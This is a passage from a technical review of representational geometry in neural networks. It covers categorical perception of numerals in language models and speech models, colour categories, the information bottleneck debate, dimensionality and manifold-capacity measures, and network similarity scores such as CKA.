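Any point on the number line might show some unevenness, so Cacioli repeated the analysis with an arbitrary boundary at 15, using the numbers 11 to 19. The continuous matrix fitted better in all six models, and the step at 15 was about as long as its neighbours. With the boundary at 150, the boundary matrix fitted better by 0.012 to 0.042, which he suggests may be leakage from the real boundary at 100. That advantage is small compared with the gains at 100, but about the size of Llama's gain at 10.

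The made-up words also suggest how large a gain can be without a real boundary. Cacioli assigned 17 words to the positions of the numbers 4 to 20. The gain was between −0.023 and 0.004 when the models had no information about the order, and between 0.004 and 0.017 when the prompt listed the words in order, although nothing marked where he put the boundary. He reads this as a trace of categorical structure that the models build from context, but it could equally be a small bias in the method. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct the gain was 0.012 for the ordered words and 0.023 for numerals, so its effect at 10 is the least secure of the six.

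For hot and cold, he used 18 temperatures from −20 to 100°C, with a boundary at about 22°C. The continuous matrix fitted better in every model, by 0.009 to 0.069. He concludes that category knowledge alone does not stretch the space when the written form doesn't change at the boundary.

That conclusion is stronger than the test allows. Cacioli acknowledges that "hot" and "cold" have no agreed boundary, since 25°C is hot for a bedroom and cold for a bath. The series also contains minus signs and runs up to a three-digit number. If changes of format stretch the space, as he argues, they would do so at several places away from 22°C and could hide a weak effect at 22°C. He suggests testing sharper categories, such as singular and plural or living and non-living things.

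### Naming the category and comparing numbers

Cacioli also asked the chat models to sort the numbers, for instance into those with one digit and those with two. Gemma's answers switched sharply at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12. Llama's changed gradually but never favoured "two digits" over "one digit", while Phi's and Mistral's stayed near 50% after he corrected for bias towards the first or second option. He calls the pattern in Gemma and Qwen "classic" categorical perception and that in the others "structural", because their representational space is stretched at the boundary even though they can't sort numbers by it.

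The models may have failed to report it in a forced choice more because of the prompts than because they lacked the information. Only Qwen switched at a consistent place across all three wordings of the question. Mistral's performance on another easy task also varied. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* it scored 50%, which is chance, at choosing the larger of two numerals, but in the later preprint the same version of the model scored at least 99.9% on a similar question.

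Comparing numerals was too easy for the four capable models to show a discrimination peak, and Phi and the base version of Llama performed at chance, so their results couldn't show one either. Cacioli dropped the discrimination hypotheses, as planned beforehand for both cases. A harder comparison, such as "nine" against "12", might produce enough errors to analyse.

He used confidence instead, measured as the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. At equal log distances, confidence was higher for pairs that crossed the boundary in every model except Phi. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct it averaged 8.39 across the boundary and 7.77 within a category. This shows that the boundary affects the output as well as the hidden layers. But the difference appeared mainly for pairs that were fairly far apart and was not significant at the smallest distances, which include the pair 9 and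 10, whereas a human discrimination peak concerns neighbouring stimuli.

### Moving activity along the category direction

A stretched layer might not affect the model's answers. Cacioli tested this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a linear probe that separates numbers below 10 from the rest. While the model compared numbers, he shifted its activity along the probe's direction. As a control, he shifted it by the same amount in ten random directions.

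| Layer | Change in confidence, category direction | Change in confidence, random directions | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The largest change, 0.621, is about 8% of the model's usual confidence. The push raised confidence at layer 5 and lowered it at layer 8, so the direction's role is not the same at every layer. The push had almost no effect at layer 16 and little more at layer 23, near the depth where the number geometry is clearest. Cacioli concludes that the model makes the comparison in early layers, and that the layer with the most orderly geometry need not be the one that matters for the answer.

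The comparison between layers isn't fair, however, because the size of the push depended on the length of the probe's weight vector, which differs from layer to layer. Suppose a later layer has the same activities as an earlier one, but ten times as large. A probe then needs weights only a tenth as large to produce the same scores, so the push is a tenth as long, and a hundredth as long relative to the activities. Random pushes also had less effect in later layers, as one would expect if pushes were weaker relative to the activities there. The category direction's advantage over random pushes at layer 23 was still about half what it was at layer 5.

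*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* describes a similar pattern for a direction that encodes how large a number is. In Llama, pushing along this direction had 4.1 times the effect of a random push at layer 5 and 1.2 times at layer 23. Cacioli warns that later layers might use the same information in a way that a push along one straight line can't reveal, and this warning applies equally to the category experiment.

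This second study isn't an independent replication, because it has the same author, method and main model. No independent replication of the numeral experiment appears to have been published by October 2026. Some numbers in the preprint are also inconsistent. For example, the fall in effect from layer 5 to layer 16 is about sixtyfold in the text, but the values in the table, 0.621 and 0.018, differ by a factor of about 35. Cacioli has released his code and stimuli, so others can check the results.

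### Does a change of spelling count?

Cacioli thinks the effect deserves to be called categorical perception. Pairs that differ equally in size are further apart in the layer when they straddle the boundary, which is what psychologists mean by warping. Researchers who study people have to infer warping from two behavioural tasks because they can't see the representation directly. Researchers can see a language model's representation, so he doesn't think the missing behavioural evidence rules out the term. The effect doesn't have to come from category learning to qualify either, since some accounts of the human effect also attribute it to breaks in the stimulus.

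The numeral result may not show categorical perception, because written numerals, unlike the sounds in a speech series, don't change in even steps. Turning 8 into 9 takes one change of character, turning 9 into 10 takes two and turning 99 into 100 takes three. According to Cacioli, Veselovsky and colleagues found in 2025 that language models' number representations mix numerical distance with this kind of spelling distance. A layer that mixed the two would have longer steps at 10 and 100, with the longest at 100, even if it represented no categories. The numeral study can't rule out this explanation because none of its model matrices included spelling distance.

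The same companion study also found that written form strongly affects these layers. Different durations written in the same unit had more similar representations than equal durations written in different units, such as "120 seconds" and "2 minutes".

But the input format alone can't explain the effect. A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments, each with its own identity number. Four of the models use more tokens for 10 than for 9. Llama uses one token each for 9, 10, 99 and 100, and a token's identity number doesn't indicate how many digits it has. Llama must therefore have learned the stretching in its representation space from text. Its gain at 100 is also among the largest, so extra tokens can't explain why the effect is stronger there. Cacioli suggests that the gap starts in the first layer and that later layers amplify it, but also reports that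 the boundary matrix had no advantage in early layers.

"Structural" and "learned" are poor alternatives for Llama because the model learned the structure. The study shows a stretch in the model's representations where the written format of numbers changes. It is still open whether the model treats one-digit numbers as a category. Training two copies of a small model on the same numbers, each with a different written format, could help answer this. If the stretch moved with the format, the format would be the cause.

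### Speech networks and ambiguous consonants

Speech offers a better series because software can turn one sound into another in small steps. De Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024), in *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, tested wav2vec 2.0 on 11-step series from "lih" to "rih" in two synthetic voices. The smaller version of the network has convolutional layers followed by 12 transformer layers. The network was first trained on 960 hours of unlabelled English speech, and one version was then trained to transcribe speech.

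They measured how close the representation of a sound X was to each end of the series:

similarity to R = D(X, L) / (D(X, L) + D(X, R)),

where D is the cosine distance and L and R are the clear "l" and "r". In the transcribing network, this measure crossed 0.5 at step 5, the same step at which the network began to prefer the letter R.

The similarity measure produces a curve that is steep in the middle even when a layer's representation changes evenly, so neither the crossing alone nor an S-shaped curve shows a stretch. If the representation turned by the same small angle at every step, its cosine distance from each end would grow with the square of its angle from that end. A sound 30% of the way from L to R would then have a similarity to R of 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or 0.16, and a sound 70% of the way would have 0.84.

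More tellingly, the boundary moved with the preceding consonant. English words can begin with "tr" but not "tl", and with "sl" but hardly ever "sr", and people hear a sound between L and R as the consonant that English allows. The transcribing network switched to R at step 4 after "t" and at step 6 after "s". This bias emerged around the fourth transformer layer. It was weaker in the network trained only on unlabelled speech, and absent from an untrained network and from one trained on recordings of background sounds. Training on speech without letters or phoneme labels was therefore enough for the network to learn something about which sounds go together.

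### Mandarin tones

*Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (Kirby, Krehan and Gubian, 2026) reports a different result for Mandarin tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words. After a syllable that ends high, a low-falling tone starts higher than usual and resembles a high-falling one. Listeners compensate for this. In an earlier experiment, they chose the low-falling tone most often after a high ending, least often after a low one, and at a rate in between when syllables were played alone.

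Kirby and colleagues made about 13,700 series of 14 steps each from recordings of 40 speakers. They ran the series through two Mandarin versions of wav2vec 2.0, one trained only on 1,000 hours of unlabelled speech and one trained further to transcribe. Using the same similarity measure as de Heer Kloots and Zuidema, they found no compensation in any layer of the version trained only on unlabelled speech. The version trained to transcribe showed only small shifts, which did not follow the human pattern.

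Kirby and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell the two tones apart. On natural speech, the probes were up to 99% correct in the higher layers. On the artificial series they showed some compensation, but for syllables without context they never produced the expected S-shaped curve, and with the transcribing network they labelled most syllables "high-falling" regardless of pitch. Kirby and colleagues point out that the probes had been trained on syllables inside whole utterances, whereas these test syllables stood alone. The failure may therefore come from the probes as much as from the network. The probes' high accuracy on familiar data did not carry over to a new kind of input.

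The two studies used different sounds, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Kirby and colleagues suggest that pitch is harder because it also depends on the speaker, the sentence's intonation and the neighbouring consonants, so the preceding tone is only one of many possible reasons for a high start. On their view, some sound categories need labels and others may not.

### How sharp is the change?

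Neither experiment measured how abruptly the representation changes along the series. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured this for several networks in *Sylber*. They took 52 pairs of rhyming words that differ in one consonant, such as "ball" and "mall", and used a model of the vocal tract to make 51 evenly spaced sounds between the words in each pair. They adjusted the ends of the series by hand so that a listener would hear the boundary near the middle.

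Their *discriminability index* converts each sound's similarity to the two ends of the series into probabilities, then averages the probability of the wrong word. A layer that jumps from "ball" to "mall" at the boundary scores 0. If the probability of "mall" rises evenly, a sound 30% of the way along gets an error of 0.3, and the average over the series is 0.25. A lower score means the layer is more categorical.

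A spectrogram, which records the energy at each frequency over time, scored 0.196. The smaller version of wav2vec 2.0 scored 0.174, and HuBERT, another network trained on unlabelled speech, scored 0.141. Sylber, the network the paper introduced, scored lowest at 0.112. Larger versions weren't consistently more categorical, since the large wav2vec 2.0 improved to 0.143 while the large HuBERT worsened to 0.170.

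The spectrogram serves the same purpose here as pixel distances do for images, and all the networks scored lower than it did. The comparison with 0.25 is less reliable because the score for an evenly spaced series depends on how similarity is computed. With the ratio of cosine distances that de Heer Kloots and Zuidema used, a representation that rotated by the same angle at each step would score about 0.15.

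Cho and colleagues call Sylber's result unexpected because its training makes no reference to categories. But Sylber is trained to give the same output throughout a syllable, using segments that an earlier network found without labels. Averaging over a segment discards small variations within it, which may be enough to produce better-separated clusters. Cho and colleagues also found that Sylber did worse on some standard speech tasks, which they attribute to its sparse structure.

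A representation can have categories and still keep continuous detail. *[b] = [d]* (Choi, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) studied speech networks across 96 languages and found directions that correspond to features such as voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords that separates "d" from "t". Subtracting the representation of "t" from that of "d" and adding the result to "p" gives "b", and adding more or less of it varies the degree of voicing. This limits how categorical speech networks can be, but their representations could still change faster along the voicing direction near a phoneme boundary.

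### Colours in language models

Most work on colour in language models has tested naming, which corresponds to the identification half of a categorical-perception experiment. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) reports a test in which GPT-4 was given colours as numerical codes and chose among 15 names. Turquoise was its most common answer for 46 of the standard colour samples, compared with 15 for people. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studies models that process both images and text, and finds the tightest categories for yellow and orange and the most variation within green. These results show which colours the models assign to each name, but they do not show whether any layer represents colours as further apart where the name changes.

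*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, reports that language models' colour words, like those of human languages, come close to the best possible trade-off between a simple vocabulary and a precise one. It also cites evidence that language models' representations recover human category boundaries but compress more than people do, losing finer distinctions that people keep.

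*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) used an odd-one-out test, which is closer to discrimination. According to *Categorical Colour Perception in artificial networks*, a summary of that study, networks trained only on images matched much of the human data, and networks trained on images with text accounted for the rest. Akbarinia concludes that colour categories don't depend on language, although colour words partly shape them as they develop. Among networks trained only on images, the categories appeared mostly in those that had learned to recognise what a scene contains or to judge its three-dimensional layout.

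## Measuring how much of a representation serves the task

Clustering and stretching describe how a layer arranges its inputs, but not how much information irrelevant to the task it keeps. For example, a layer can separate dogs from cats and still encode the colour of the sofa behind them. Researchers have tried to measure this excess in terms of information, the number of directions in which the representations vary, and how hard the classes are to separate.

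### The information bottleneck

The first approach compares two quantities. I(X;T) is the mutual information between the input X and the layer's activity T, or how much the activity reveals about the input. I(T;Y) is the same quantity for the activity and the label Y. The *information bottleneck* method, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, looks for the representation that minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y),

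where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth relative to a bit about the input.

Identifying one of the 64 images that Granato and colleagues used takes 6 bits, or six yes-or-no questions, if all the images are equally likely. Colour, shape and size account for 2 bits each. If the task is to sort by colour, a layer that encodes everything has I(X;T) = 6 and I(T;Y) = 2, while a layer that encodes only colour has 2 for both. Lower scores are better. With β = 3, the first layer scores 0 and the second −4, so the second is better. With β = 0.5, they score 5 and 1, and a layer that encodes nothing is better than both because it scores 0.

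Statisticians call the colour-only layer a *minimal sufficient statistic*, because it keeps everything in the image that bears on the label and nothing more. By this standard, 4 of the first layer's 6 bits are unnecessary for sorting by colour, though another task might need them.

### Does training compress?

*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) tracked these two quantities in a network during training. Each input had 12 binary digits, so there were few enough patterns (4,096) to list them all. The patterns fell into 64 groups, and the label depended only on the group, so an ideal layer needed to keep at most 6 of the input's 12 bits. The network had seven hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2, and its units used the tanh function, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1.

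Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training across 50 random starts. The layers first gained information about the label in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. They attributed the loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights using small random samples of the data. They believed this compression was largely why deep networks did not overfit.

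If they were right, training would make layers task-efficient without an explicit objective for it, and this efficiency would explain generalisation. Both claims depend on how they measured I(X;T).

### What the bins measure

In a deterministic (noiseless) network, any difference in activity distinguishes two inputs. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, point out that I(X;T), the mutual information between the input and the representation, is then generally infinite for continuous inputs. For 4,096 equally likely patterns, it would stay at 12 bits as long as each pattern produced different activity.

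Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got values that change during training by sorting each unit's activity into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Two inputs then count as the same if every unit's activity falls into the same bin for both. But the network itself still uses the exact activities, not the bins.

Saxe and colleagues show the effect of binning in a model with a single hidden unit. The input x has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the unit's activity is tanh(wx), where w is the weight. With 30 bins, the measured information is 2.6 bits for w = 0.1, 4.9 bits for w = 1, 2.0 bits for w = 10 and 1.2 bits for w = 100. A small weight concentrates the activities in the few bins around zero. A moderate weight spreads them over all the bins, and a large one pushes nearly all of them into the two outermost bins, which show only the sign of x. Weights usually grow during training,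 so binning alone would be expected to make the measured information rise and then fall, even though the exact activity determines x at all four weights. With two bins instead of 30, the measure would be 1 bit at every weight.

The ReLU function, which most modern networks use in some form, sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It has no upper limit at which activities can accumulate. As the weight grows, half the inputs stay in the zero bin and the rest spread over more and more bins, so the information in this model only increases.

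Adding fixed noise, the usual alternative to binning, is just as arbitrary. In a ReLU network, halving the weights and biases into a hidden layer and doubling the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged. The hidden activations are half as large, so noise of a fixed size hides more of the input. Two networks that generalise identically can therefore have different values of I(X;T).

### How the dispute stands

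Full-sized experiments supported the one-unit model. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with the original code. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the phase disappeared from all the ReLU layers. The same happened in larger networks trained on MNIST. They also trained tanh networks on the whole dataset at each step. This removes the randomness that supposedly caused the compression, but the networks compressed just as much.

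Compression and good generalisation each occurred without the other. ReLU networks generalised well without compressing, and tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while overfitting. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had themselves seen something similar with little training data, where the compression phase seemed to discard information the network needed.

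Reviewers have drawn different conclusions. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) accepts that activation functions that level off at both ends cause the compression phase. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) objects that Saxe and colleagues relied mainly on binning, and reports compression with estimators that adjust to the network's activity. But *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard convolutional networks even with tanh, which neither account predicts. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), Schwartz-Ziv himself, working with Alemi, found none in ensembles of infinitely wide networks. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) still describes the results for supervised networks as inconsistent.

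This evidence contradicts the strong claim that a separate compression phase explains why deep networks generalise. It is less clear when a falling I(X;T) reflects a real change in the representation. In networks with genuine internal noise, I(X;T) is finite and well defined. *Information Bottleneck* describes a 2019 study of such networks, which found that compression occurred because the representations clustered. *To Compress or Not to Compress* cites work from 2021 that equates the falling values with geometric compression. So I(X;T), though meant to be independent of geometry, tracks the distances that the categoricality index measures directly.

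One experiment by Saxe and colleagues is more relevant to efficiency. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 determined the answer and 70 were irrelevant, and computed the information about each group separately, assuming a fixed amount of noise. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones rose. The total, I(X;T), showed no compression, so measuring it alone would not have revealed that the network was learning to ignore the irrelevant inputs.

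### Usable information

I(T;Y) assumes an ideal decoder, so it can be high even when a linear probe can't read out the category. Suppose a layer has two units that are either on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. The category is A when the two units agree and B when they differ. The units' activity determines the category, so I(T;Y) is 1 bit. But no flat boundary separates A from B, and the best probabilistic linear probe assigns 50% to each category on every input.

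In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed measuring *usable information* instead. The researcher chooses a family of predictors, such as linear probes. Usable information is how much the family's best average log loss falls when the predictors are given the representation. In this example it is 0 bits for linear probes. If the next layer adds a unit that is on when the first two units agree, the usable information rises to 1 bit. Usable information can therefore rise with depth, although I(T;Y) cannot.

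Researchers can estimate this quantity from a finite sample, without bins or added noise, but the result depends on the family of probes they choose. It also covers only the information they test for. To find out whether a dog classifier encodes sofas, they have to label the sofas and train a second probe on them.

### Counting directions of variation

Dimension measures need no labels for the surplus. The most common is the *participation ratio*. It starts from the covariance matrix of the representations, whose eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, and computes

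(Σλ)²/Σλ².

If the variances are 4, 4, 1 and 1, their sum is 10 and the sum of their squares is 34, so the participation ratio is 100/34, or about 2.9. The layer varies along four directions, but the ratio is below 4 because two of the variances are smaller than the others. If all four were equal, the ratio would be 4.

In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compute the participation ratio for each class separately and average the results, so it measures variation within classes. They also compute the *numerical rank*, which counts every direction whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. The two measures can differ widely. If one direction has variance 1 and 99 others each have variance 0.01, the participation ratio is 3.9 and the numerical rank is 100. Which number better describes the layer's dimensionality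 depends on whether the small variations matter for the task.

Chou and colleagues call the participation ratio task-agnostic, and the example of the eight sounds shows why. Position on the series from /ba/ to /da/ has a variance of 1.25 and loudness a variance of 25, which gives a ratio of 1.1. Removing either feature lowers the ratio to 1, even though only position distinguishes the two categories. Variance contributes to the ratio in the same way whether or not it is relevant to the task, so the ratio cannot distinguish a layer that has discarded irrelevant variation from one that has discarded the variation the task requires.

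*Intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to say where a point lies within the set of representations, even if that set is curved. Estimators typically measure how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from a point. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a surface.

Intrinsic dimension and participation ratio can differ widely, as the example of hue shows. A single angle specifies any hue, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. Suppose a layer encodes the angle θ with ten units whose activities are cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on up to cos 5θ and sin 5θ. Over all hues these activities have equal variances and no correlation, so the participation ratio is 10. The representations form a closed curve that spans ten dimensions. A linear probe can use all ten to divide the hue circle into categories, so the extra dimensions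 are useful even though intrinsic dimension doesn't count them.

Intrinsic dimension has its own weakness, because estimates of it depend on scale. If a little noise is added in every direction to points on a curve in ten-dimensional space, an estimator that uses only the closest neighbours will give a dimension of ten, and one that uses more distant neighbours will give a dimension of one. Chou and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ansuini and colleagues in which networks with a low intrinsic dimension in the last layer tended to classify test images better. This correlation is with accuracy on the task the networks were trained on, so it gives no reason to think the missing dimensions would be useless for other tasks.

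### How many dimensions do the classes need?

A third family of measures quantifies how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes. These measures treat each class as a *class manifold*, the cloud of representations that its images form. If the clouds are easy to separate, they should remain separable after a researcher discards most of the layer's dimensions at random.

The test uses *random projections*. For a layer with 512 units, for example, the researcher draws 50 random directions, replaces each image's 512 activities with its coordinates along those directions, and checks whether a flat boundary still separates the classes. The researcher repeats this with many random draws. The *critical number of neurons*, N_crit, is the smallest number of directions for which the separation succeeds in at least half of the draws.

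The eight sounds again serve as a small example, with activities measured from their average because the boundary in this theory passes through zero. With both dimensions kept, the categories are separable. Projected onto one random line, they stay separable only if the line lies within 5.7 degrees of the position axis, which happens 6% of the time, so N_crit is 2. In the layer without loudness, every projection keeps them separable, so N_crit is 1. A probe on the full layer would separate the categories perfectly in both cases, but random projection shows that loudness makes them harder to separate.

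*Manifold capacity* is P/N_crit, where P is the number of classes. *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* (Kuoch, Chou and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that runs from 0 to 2 and approximates it as (1 + R⁻²)/D. Here R is the radius of the classes' point clouds relative to the distance of their centres from zero, and D is the clouds' dimension. Capacity is therefore high when the clouds are small and low-dimensional.

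### The GLUE framework

Chou and colleagues use a refinement called GLUE, short for "Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency", which concentrates on the points that affect the boundaries between classes. Most dog images, for example, lie far from the cat images, and moving them slightly would not change any boundary. For each of many random directions, GLUE selects one *anchor point* from each class, which may be an image or a weighted average of several. For two classes, it chooses the pair for which the plane through both points and zero contains as much of the random direction as possible. Anchor points resemble the support vectors of a support vector machine, the few examples that fix the position of the widest possible gap between two classes. However, GLUE averages over the random directions instead of seeking the one best boundary.

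Averages over the anchor points give three measures, which combine as

N_crit = P·D_eff / [Ψ_eff(1 + R_eff⁻²)].

The effective dimension D_eff is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points vary within a class. The effective radius R_eff is the size of that variation relative to the class centres. The utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1.

With P = 2, R_eff = 1 and Ψ_eff = 0.9, a D_eff of 10 gives an N_crit of 20/1.8, about 11.1. Lowering D_eff to 6 lowers N_crit to 6.7. If D_eff stays at 10 and R_eff falls to 0.5, N_crit is 4.4. Lower dimension, smaller radius and higher utility each make the classes easier to separate.

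The formula divides up N_crit. Let a be N_crit, let b be the same kind of average computed only from how the anchor points deviate from their class centres, and let c be b after discounting for the distance of those centres. Chou and colleagues define D_eff as b/P, R_eff² as c/(b − c) and Ψ_eff as c/a. In the first example, a is 11.1, b is 20 and c is 10. Substituting the definitions into the formula cancels b and c and leaves a.

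Utility is therefore the share of the separation problem that comes from variation within classes. Suppose training shrinks every class towards a point while D_eff stays at 10, which is possible because D_eff depends on the directions of the variation rather than its size. At R_eff = 0.1, c is 0.2, and a is at least 1 because separating even two single points takes one dimension, so Ψ_eff is at most 0.2. At R_eff = 0.01, it is at most 0.002. Ψ_eff goes to zero as the classes collapse to points, as in neural collapse.

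By then the classes are about as separable as they can be, and further shrinking only removes detail. Chou and colleagues describe low utility as a sign of excessive or inefficient compression.

The bottleneck method and GLUE thus give different results for the same layer. If a layer maps the 64 images to four points, one per colour, it is ideal for sorting by colour under the bottleneck method, because any further detail would be waste. Its utility is near zero under GLUE, where compression that no longer helps separation is inefficient. Neither result is wrong, but the bottleneck method assumes that the current task is the only one. GLUE is more useful to someone who may need the lost detail, and Chou and colleagues use D_eff and Ψ_eff to predict performance on classes absent from training.

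The values depend on several choices. Chou and colleagues take 50 images per class, transform the data so that the classes are linearly separable, and then analyse the classes in pairs. The values can be used to compare networks measured in the same way, but a D_eff of 10 does not correspond to ten nameable features.

### Surplus that another task can use

Kuoch and colleagues compared ten ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, three with labels and seven without. They showed the networks pictures of 64 three-dimensional objects in eight categories, varying each object's size, position and rotation against an unrelated background. In the later layers, the networks trained with labels had higher capacity because their class manifolds were smaller in both radius and dimension. Recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques were closer to the networks trained without labels.

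The networks trained without labels carry more surplus, as measured by capacity. But their class manifolds were more closely aligned, meaning that images within different categories varied in similar directions. Kuoch and colleagues found that stronger alignment went with smaller errors when they used linear regression to read out features such as an object's position. So the variation that lowers capacity for classifying an image as a bear may also allow one simple readout to locate both bears and apples. These are correlations across a small set of networks, so they don't show that alignment causes the better readout.

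### Mixing unsupervised and reward-based learning

Granato and colleagues varied the amount of surplus deliberately. Their network has a first layer that learns the images in advance and a second layer that learns during the task. Each weight in the second layer changes by

λ × (unsupervised update) + (1 − λ) × (reward update).

The unsupervised update makes the layer better at reconstructing its input. The reward update makes a pattern of activity more likely if it led to a higher reward than expected. A perfect response earns a reward of 1. The more than 1,000 simulations covered five values of λ with each of the three sorting rules, and a second layer of either 10 or 50 units.

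| λ | Final reward, 10 units | Final reward, 50 units | How the representations group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reward learning) | 0.81 | 0.92 | By colour, whatever the rule |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | By colour, whatever the rule |
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.95 | By the sorting rule |
| 0.001 | 0.92 | 0.93 | By the sorting rule, more tightly |
| 0 (reward learning only) | 0.90 | 0.93 | Collapsed to about four points |

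The best balance of unsupervised and reward learning performed only slightly better than reward learning alone. With 10 units, λ = 0.001 narrowly beat pure reward learning (p < 0.05), and λ = 0.01 did not differ from it significantly. With the colour rule and 10 units, or the size rule and 50 units, the five settings did not differ significantly. "Balance" is also a loose term for settings that multiply the unsupervised update by 0.01 or 0.001, although the raw updates may differ in size.

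The results without reward learning are more informative about waste. With 10 units, this version scored 0.92 when the rule was colour, but only 0.75 for shape and 0.76 for size. Unsupervised learning is biased towards colour because colour changes many pixels in these images, while the difference between a circle and a square changes few. It was therefore efficient for the colour rule and wasteful for the other two. With 50 units, the score for shape rose to 0.93. Surplus detail did most harm when there were few units, because it left fewer of them for useful detail.

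Granato and colleagues had the network reconstruct the images from its second layer to see what that layer retained. Reconstruction error rose with the share of reward learning (a correlation of 0.68). At the intermediate settings, the network reconstructed coloured blobs without a definite shape when it sorted by colour, and typical shapes without colour when it sorted by shape. They reduced these reconstructions to two dimensions and measured their clusters with an algorithm set to find four. The evidence for categories is therefore the features shared within each cluster, not the number of clusters.

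With reward alone, the layer sometimes lost even information that its own task required. In one example with the size rule, the network used essentially three clusters for four sizes. If two sizes share one pattern, the layer carries only 1.5 of the 2 bits the task requires, so a very compressed layer isn't necessarily a minimal sufficient representation.

Granato and colleagues expected the intermediate models to generalise and adapt best, and the purely reward-driven model to do worst because it loses the most detail unrelated to its task. They did not test this, because each simulation used only one rule. They propose training a network on one rule, freezing its perceptual layers, and then teaching it to sort by different categories, which would show how much the lost detail matters.

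## Comparing two networks: what similarity scores capture and miss

The categoricality index, the participation ratio and the GLUE measures each describe one network at a time. Two networks can have the same values on all of them but represent different pairs of dogs as similar. To find out whether two networks have learned the same thing, researchers show both networks the same images and compare the representations. RSA does this by correlating the two RDMs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and the Procrustes distance, two common alternatives, start from the activities rather than from RDMs.

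### CKA and Procrustes distance

Let X be a table of the first network's activities, with a row for each image and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the second network. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Each entry of XᵀY shows how far a unit in one network rises and falls with a unit in the other. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. If each network has only one unit, CKA is the squared correlation between the two units.

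For the *Procrustes distance*, the researcher centres both tables, scales each so that its squared entries add up to 1, and then rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible. The distance is the mismatch that remains,

min over T of ‖X − YT‖,

where T is any rotation or reflection. It is 0 for two identical shapes and √2, about 1.41, when the two sets of activities have nothing in common.

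Suppose two networks, each with one unit, are given images of four dogs and four cars. Network 1 places the dogs at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the cars at 10, 11, 12 and 13. Network 2 places the same dogs, listed in the same order, at 1, 3, 0 and 2, and the cars at 11, 13, 10 and 12. Both networks separate the dogs from the cars in the same way, but they differ in which dogs they represent as similar, because no two dogs that are neighbours in one network are neighbours in the other.

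The two category means lie 5 above and 5 below the overall mean, so they contribute 8 × 25 = 200 to the sum of products between the networks. Differences within the categories contribute 0 because the two orders are uncorrelated. Within each network, the squared deviations from the overall mean add up to 210. CKA is therefore 200²/210², or about 0.91.

| | All eight images | The four dogs |
|---|---|---|
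| CKA | 0.91 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.31 | 1.41 |
| Correlation between RDMs | 0.90 | −0.80 |

All three measures show close agreement on the eight images but none on the dogs alone. CKA also depends on the size of the gap between categories. It rises from 0.58 when the cars start at 4, so that all eight images are evenly spaced, to 0.98 when they start at 20, although the networks' disagreement about the individual dogs and cars stays the same.

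### What each measure ignores

Rotations and changes of overall scale don't affect CKA or the Procrustes distance, but stretching some directions more than others does. In the example of the eight sounds, one unit encodes position on the series from /ba/ to /da/ and another encodes loudness. If a second network multiplies the position unit by 10 and divides the loudness unit by 10, the CKA between the two layers is 0.05. Yet both layers hold the same information, since either can be computed exactly from the other.

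*Linear predictivity* would give this pair a perfect score, because it measures how well a linear regression predicts one network's activities from the other's. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which looks for the pairs of directions that correlate best, also ignores unequal stretching. This flexibility can make corresponding layers harder to identify. When Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA in 2019, they tried to match each layer with its counterpart in networks trained from different random starts, and CKA succeeded where linear regression and CCA failed. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) points out that this comparison may have been unfair to the flexible methods, because Kornblith and colleagues did not test them on held-out images.

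CKA can be high even for unrelated layers when the layers are wide and images are few. If two layers respond to 1,000 images with random, unrelated activity, their CKA is about 0.09 with 100 units in each layer and about 0.91 with 10,000. Random patterns in a very wide layer are all roughly the same distance apart, so any two such layers have nearly the same distances between images. A high CKA is therefore evidence of agreement only if it is well above the CKA for shuffled or random data.

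### Dogs aren't cars

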